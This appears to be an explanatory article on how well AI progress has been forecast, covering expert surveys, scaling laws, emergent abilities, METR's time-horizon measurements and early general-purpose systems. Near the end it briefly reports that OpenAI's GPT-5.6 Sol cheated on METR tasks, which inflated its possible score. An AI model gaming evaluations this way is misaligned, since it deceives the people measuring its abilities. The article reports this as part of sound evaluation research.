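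The panel's experts and superforecasters now expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they did before. Among the 264 who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026, the expected impact on a ten-point scale rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Superforecasters started lower, so their forecasts are now close to the experts'.

One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected to the question's design, and Bouchard and another critic pointed out that a share of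 votes is different from a probability.

Suppose that you give rapid progress a 20 percent chance. You think that 90 percent of panelists would recognise it if it happened, and that 10 percent would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The share you should expect is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

so your answer would be 26 percent, although your probability is 20. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress. The correction describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many participants had understood it, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

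The institute had a good reason for the indirect wording, because a vote in 2030 will provide an answer to score the forecasts against. But it could have asked for the probability as well. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

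### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

His own forecasts for the panel, made in August 2025, were higher than most. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

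Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. He also thought about gains in percentage points. When scores are low, an effort similar to the one that doubled a score from 2 to 4 percent may later double it from 10 to 20 percent. He would have guessed 12 percent.

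Revenue again grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on two benchmarks and too high on a third. 2026 has been harder to forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey and wrote Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), made new predictions in mid-January 2026. By early March, the one for time horizons already looked too low.

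Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. This is a generous standard, since a forecast could be wrong by a factor of three and still count as only a little too optimistic. For comparison, Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess was wrong by a factor of four.

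The leaders' boldest statements also did worse than the rule implies. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both predictions as missed. The website deliberately collects the highest-profile predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so it cannot show how accurate company leaders usually are.

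### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, contains many numbers with dates. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on these measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed 20 months after publication, in December 2026, would take

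20 / 0.65 ≈ 31 months

and arrive in November 2027.

The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

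The average depends on how one combines these results. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to average within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Weighting every prediction equally would have given more flattering figures, with a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

In July 2026 they revised the estimate to about 75 percent, and later gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Faster progress in 2026 may explain part of the increase, but the new assessment also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the figures are not fully comparable. They said their biggest error was expecting much more public concern about AI than there was, as AI Digest's participants also had.

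Todd notes that the scenario showed what the authors considered the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. A pace below 100 percent therefore does not mean that they had been sure of faster progress. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

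### Who was wrong, and in which direction?

The direction of the errors depended on both the forecasters and the subject.

| Forecasters and date | Subject | Time ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH and MMLU | 10 months | Much too low |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Benchmarks | Mostly up to about 2 years | Too low |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Computing power and number of papers | Mostly up to about 2 years | Too high |
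| Specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold medal | Almost 3 years | Probability too low |
| AI Digest, end of 2024 | Five benchmarks | 1 year | Two close, two too low, one too high |
| AI Digest, end of 2024 | Revenue | 1 year | About half the actual figure |
| AI Digest, end of 2024 | Public concern | 1 year | About three times the actual figure |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | Many measures combined | Up to 9 months | Too fast |
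| Expert panel, 2026 | Time horizon | 8 months | Nearly reached within 3 weeks |

Forecasts of benchmark scores were usually too low. The clearest exceptions came from people who already expected very fast progress and people who answered just after a surprising result. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory erred in both directions. Revenue grew much faster than people expected, and public concern grew much more slowly.

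Forecasting only a short time ahead did little to prevent errors. Hypermind's forecasters were wrong by a factor of four after ten months, while AI Digest's were almost exactly right about two benchmarks after a year. One new model can raise a record by more than a year's expected progress, so forecasting the record partly means guessing when a company will publish. Over a longer interval, the publication date matters less, but there is more time for new methods to appear.

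Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would quickly show which forecasters deserve more weight on similar questions, but they may be less helpful in judging who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

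## How much can be predicted from computing power and past scores?

Most of the forecasters in these contests relied at least partly on judgement. Other researchers fit a formula to past measurements and extend it. The best-tested formulas use a language model's size and the amount of text it learns from to estimate how accurately it will predict the next piece of a text.

### How error falls with size and data

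Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's prediction error, meaning its average penalty per token on text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A / N^α is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra error from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

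Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (2 × 10¹⁰)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so this model needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. In the table, each model uses 100 times as much computing power as the one above it.

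| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations | Predicted error | Error above the minimum of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |

Every hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable error. These figures use natural logarithms, so an error of 2.58 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8 percent (e^−2.58). For the largest model, the probability is about 15 percent.

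The formula contains no dates. To turn it into a forecast, one must also guess how fast computing power will grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a hundredfold increase takes

log(100) / log(4) ≈ 3.3 years

but only if companies keep paying for it.

### A law that changed after two years

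Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had already found this kind of regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their results, ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent. They also advised developers to use extra computing power mostly for larger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times as much would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

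Hoffmann and colleagues found that when computing power grows tenfold, model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

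Hypermind's forecasters had underestimated this MMLU result by ten points in 2022. A prediction based on computing power alone would also have been too low, because the improvement came from using the same computing power better.

The newer formula had faults too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and estimated different constants, including a minimum error of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For the three models in the table, their constants change the predicted error by at most about 0.05. The choice of constants therefore has little effect on predictions for models like those already measured, but a large effect on estimates of how low the error can eventually go.

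### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tested its scaling law on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a curve to the results of models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after training began, they very accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a set of the company's code that they had kept out of the training text.

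OpenAI researchers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The researchers averaged the logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten. Small models' rare successes can therefore reveal a trend long before the ordinary score noticeably rises.

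This works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the one group it published a chart for, and it reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The trend among earlier models did not hold for GPT-4 on another test, called hindsight neglect. In this test, models judge whether a decision was sensible, regardless of whether the result was lucky or unlucky. For example, accepting a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even if the person wins. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on these questions, but GPT-4 got nearly all of them right.

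OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders cannot repeat the predictions. The report is good evidence that a developer can forecast its own model's prediction error. The evidence for predicting abilities is much weaker, since it covers one programming test without its hardest problems.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Prediction error is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill, so a model could learn to multiply without noticeably changing the average.

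In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

GPT-3 could not tell whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but three times as many parameters, did better than guessing. GPT-3's scores on this task had not risen with model size, so a researcher who extended that trend would have concluded that larger models would not help.

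Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. The model's chance of completing the task is then q¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
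|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all be correct, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 percent lifts the success rate from 11 to 60 percent. Someone who sees only the success rate may think the model has suddenly acquired a new ability, although it improved gradually at every step.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for answers with some correct digits, the jump turned into a smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in the scores of image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

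This explanation of many of the jumps is convincing, but it does not make them harmless or easy to forecast. The strict score is often the one that matters, because a proof with one false step is not a proof. Small errors in forecasting accuracy per step also become larger errors over a whole task. If a forecaster expects 94 percent accuracy per step and the model reaches 96, the forecast for a ten-step task is 54 percent and the result is 66.

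Partial credit does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that, even with scores that allow gradual change, performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's prediction error fell below a certain value, and then began to improve.

### Can scores be forecast from scale?

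Several recent studies have tried to predict a large model's test scores from smaller ones, with mixed results.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones. It first predicted a model's error on the correct answers to a test, then used this error to predict its score. The small models together took 1 percent of the computing power of the two larger models. The predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

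A multiple-choice score is hard to predict partly because it depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a model gives Canberra a 30 percent probability of being Australia's capital. It answers correctly if it gives Sydney 25 percent and wrongly if it gives Sydney 35. More training may raise both numbers, so a forecaster has to predict which rises faster. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

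Lourie, Hu and Cho are the most sceptical. Their paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), re-examined existing results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly minor changes, such as measuring prediction error on a different text, could completely alter the trend.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, and found that a simple formula linked computing power directly to scores on several popular tests. The formula predicted larger models' scores more accurately than the two-step method did.

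These findings are compatible, because Krajewski and colleagues controlled how they trained their models, while Lourie and colleagues compared results from different set-ups. A developer with a fixed training method can predict scores much more accurately than an outsider comparing different companies' models.

Outsiders may still be able to estimate the best score possible with a given amount of computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this using thousands of test results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For most kinds of test, the limit they estimated from older models also held for newer ones. But the limit kept rising for mathematical reasoning, where researchers' forecasts have also been most wrong.

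Both sides of the dispute now largely accept that strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but they still disagree about how many tasks are predictable in practice. No method yet reliably predicts an ability that smaller models show no sign of, which is why OpenAI had to leave the hardest programming problems out of its forecast.

### Extending an S-shaped curve

Most forecasters know nothing about a future model's training and have to work from past scores. A score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot rise in a straight line forever. It usually follows an S-shaped curve. At first nearly all the questions are too hard, so a better model barely changes the score. The score rises fastest when many questions are near the limit of what the model can do, and slows when only the hardest remain.

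One can straighten such a curve by converting each score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding about 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the odds of a correct answer. The table shows the effect of this same gain at different points on the curve.

| Score before | Score after the same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

A rise from 2 to 4 percent may therefore be as large an improvement as one from 50 to 67 percent. Todd's rule that each doubling is an equal gain is close enough for low scores, but it fails for higher ones, because it would treat a rise from 50 to 100 percent as equal to one from 2 to 4 percent.

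The method can also fail. Some participants in AI Digest's survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified were on the steep part of their curve and would soon approach 90 percent, but they reached only 80.9 percent. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling. Between 5 and 10 percent of the benchmark's problems are probably faulty, so the curve may level off below 100 percent. The many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems, though no single model had solved that many.

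The choice of starting point can matter even more. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025, when the best score on FrontierMath was 40.7 percent, expected the past year's gain in log-odds to repeat. From o3's 24 percent, the odds grew by a factor of 2.2, which implies a score of 60 percent at the end of 2026. From the 2 percent just before o3, they grew by a factor of 34, which implies 96 percent. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The second calculation would have been nearly right, but the forecaster had no good reason in 2025 to prefer it.

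### How METR measures time horizons

Benchmarks also have no common unit, so 60 percent on a mathematics test can't be compared with 60 percent on a programming test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using the time humans take to complete a task as the unit.

METR tests AI models on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

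METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that one can rearrange as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. The number h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, since p is one-half when t equals h. The number β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. A task of 1.2 hours then gives

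p = 1 / (1 + 0.1^0.6) ≈ 0.80

so the model's 80 percent time horizon is only a tenth of its 50 percent horizon.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and the model may finish them sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

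The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
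| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. The last two columns below follow from the doubling times that METR published in January 2026.

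| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time of AI models' time horizon since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Even if the trend continues exactly, that uncertainty alone means a five-hour horizon could grow to anywhere from 24 to 53 hours in a year.

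Ajeya Cotra had to choose between these trends in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra, who now works at METR, had raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

### How much is uncertain

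The length of the horizon is much less certain than its rate of growth. In March, METR found that using a different set of similar tasks could often double or halve a model's horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks, since Opus 4.6 was especially good at a few of the public ones and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

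The human times are also rough. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50 percent line at a shorter task length.

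Many of these errors affect all models in a similar way. If every horizon is really half as long as METR reports, the ratio between any two of them stays the same, and so does the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remained untested. If so, it underestimated the length of the long tasks in particular, and the doubling time is wrong too.

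In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether equal ratios of task length represent equal progress. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems separately from how long it took people. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

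This means that part of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier than it looks on METR's chart. Recent models have been moving through the range where each doubling is harder, yet they have been doubling faster, so this does not suggest that recent progress is exaggerated. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

### What the tasks leave out

The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, the AI publication *Transformer* objects to people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large part of the workforce. METR itself warns against this reading. Its tasks have clear instructions, and a program scores the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also compares AI with someone new to a project, who takes longer than an experienced employee. It found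 that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks. A project that would take one person many months usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel, whereas an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide because each action depends on the one before. If AI systems can reliably do two-week pieces and also divide up the work, they may be able to handle projects of almost any length, and we would learn little from a horizon measured in months. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a project well may itself take weeks and require understanding the whole project.

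Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

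These results support one important criticism, that the trend for tasks a computer can check does not carry over directly to other work. They do not show that judgement is improving slowly. METR would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks to find out whether it is.

### The speed-up since 2024

Benchmark scores, like time horizons, provide evidence that progress has become faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

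The exact dates are less reliable because Epoch AI's figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also notes that its method looks for a single moment of change, whereas progress may speed up gradually.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. This date fits the change in METR's horizons well but is five months after the change in Epoch AI's index, so reasoning models may be only part of the explanation.

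The older scaling laws could not have predicted this change because they leave out reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on an answer. They relate a model's size and the amount of its training text to its prediction error. A reasoning model can therefore score much higher than an earlier model with the same prediction error.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace is probably temporary. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by only 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the budget, but makes the total 5.5 times higher if it starts at half. The post therefore forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The argument is sound, but there was no clear sign of a slowdown by late 2026.

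Progress has also outpaced the trend when models answer without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later study by the same researchers, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain because the model solved most of the test tasks, but even the low end of the study's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

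### When the test runs out

A test stops being useful for forecasting once the best models solve nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. Scores then level off even if AI is still improving quickly, so a forecaster who extends the curve may mistake the limit of the test for a limit of the technology.

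Time horizons have this problem too. They were supposed to avoid it, because a task can always be longer, but somebody has to write the long tasks and find people to complete them. Of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in May, it also added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

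A month later, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. On the 89-day trend, that difference is more than a year of progress.

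## Can one forecast when a narrow system becomes general?

A trend line extends scores on tasks that people already measure. It cannot show when AI will be able to do tasks that nobody has measured, which is what most people want to know when they ask about general AI.

The word "general" has at least three meanings here. A general method works in many fields, but people have to set it up or train it separately for each one. A versatile system is a single trained system that does many different tasks. An adaptable system can also do tasks unlike any in its training.

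### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) between 1957 and 1959, soon after the Logic Theorist. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which a program finds a difference between the current situation and the goal and looks for an action that reduces that difference. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal.

One of the puzzles GPS solved is about a monkey in a room with a box and some bananas that hang out of reach. The program can reason backwards from the goal:

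- The monkey does not have the bananas. Grabbing them would help, but the monkey is too low.
- Climbing onto the box would raise the monkey, but the box is not under the bananas.
- Pushing the box would put it there, but the monkey is not next to the box.
- Walking to the box is possible straight away.

The solution is therefore to walk, push, climb and grab.

The same procedure can be applied to other problems. In 1969 George Ernst and Newell reported that GPS had solved 11 kinds of problem, including some integrals from calculus. But for each kind, somebody had to give the program a list of objects and actions, the conditions for each action, and a table showing which actions reduce which differences. Once a person has written down that climbing onto a box raises the monkey, much of the monkey puzzle is already solved.

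GPS was therefore a general method, though only for small, well-defined problems. It was not versatile, because it could do nothing until someone had described the problem, and the description of one problem was little help with the next. EMYCIN later had much the same limitation. A program that could switch from logic to puzzles probably encouraged Simon when he made his 1960 forecast about "any work that a man can do".

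### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs became more general in a few years. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then by playing against itself. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules and practice against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training. (Thousands of specialised chips were generating practice games during those hours.)

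MuZero followed in 2019. It learned to predict the consequences of its own moves, so it did not need the rules for how a move changes the game. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

At each step people had to supply less knowledge, so the method had become more general. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that beat Stockfish could not play Go. Language models became versatile first, although a forecaster who extended this trend in 2019 might have expected general AI to come from programs that mastered increasingly complicated games.

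The method spread beyond games, mainly to problems where a system can practice easily and its attempts can be scored clearly. In 2024 DeepMind combined it with a language model in AlphaProof, which proved Mathematical Olympiad problems in a formal language that a computer can check.

### Are language models adaptable?

Language models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 are versatile, since the same network can translate, answer questions and do arithmetic. It is much harder to tell whether they are adaptable. A model may answer a question about an obscure tax rule because it can reason about unfamiliar rules, or because its training text included a page on that rule. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that outsiders cannot know which tasks are unusual for a model, because they do not know what its training data contained.

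Forecasting when a narrow system becomes general may matter less than it seems. If developers can train a model on nearly every kind of office work, it could do most of that work without being very adaptable. But someone would have to collect training material for each job, so progress would depend on how quickly companies did this and how much they were willing to spend.

### Which signs came first?

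The cost of adding a new task fell a long way before versatile AI reached the public.

| System | What people had to supply for a new task |
|---|---|
| GPS, 1957–59 | A hand-written description of objects, actions and differences |
| EMYCIN, 1970s | Dozens or hundreds of rules from a specialist |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | The rules of the game and a new round of training on thousands of chips |
| BERT, Google's language model of 2018 | Labelled examples, often thousands, and a few hours of further training |
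| GPT-3, 2020 | An instruction and perhaps a few examples |

This sign would have helped a forecaster tell GPS from GPT-3. It would also have counted against Cyc, because the work Cyc needed for each task never fell, though it was supposed to once Cyc could learn by reading. However, a system that needs little work for each task can still perform badly, as GPT-2's poor summaries had shown.

Success on tasks outside a system's training is more direct evidence of generality. GPT-2 had some success of this kind in February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo was one of the people who drew the right conclusion from its successor, GPT-3. But Hypermind's forecasters also made their predictions after GPT-3 appeared, and they greatly underestimated the next year's scores on MATH and MMLU. The early successes therefore showed that language models would be able to do many kinds of tasks,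 but not how soon they would do them well.

The number of tasks a system can do is a poor sign of generality if people trained it on each one. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It had learned most of them from examples of the same tasks. One of its developers, Nando de Freitas, wrote that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was to make such models bigger and better, but Gato did not lead directly to general AI.

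Scores on different tests also began to rise together. Google's BERT, released in 2018, set records on 11 language tests after a little extra training for each. Previously, researchers had often designed a separate system for every test. All 11 tests were about language, though, so the results could not show whether the same network would learn to program or do mathematics.

Nobody can work out from this history how long a narrow system usually takes to become general, because it includes only one clear case of a narrow technique producing a highly versatile system. People also chose the signs that this was happening after they knew the outcome.

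### A common factor in test scores

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can summarise this pattern with a factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation among people.

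If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the factor's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four tests are unrelated, r is zero and the share is 25 percent. If r is 0.9, the share is 92.5 percent, and you can learn nearly everything about how a person or an AI model did from one number.

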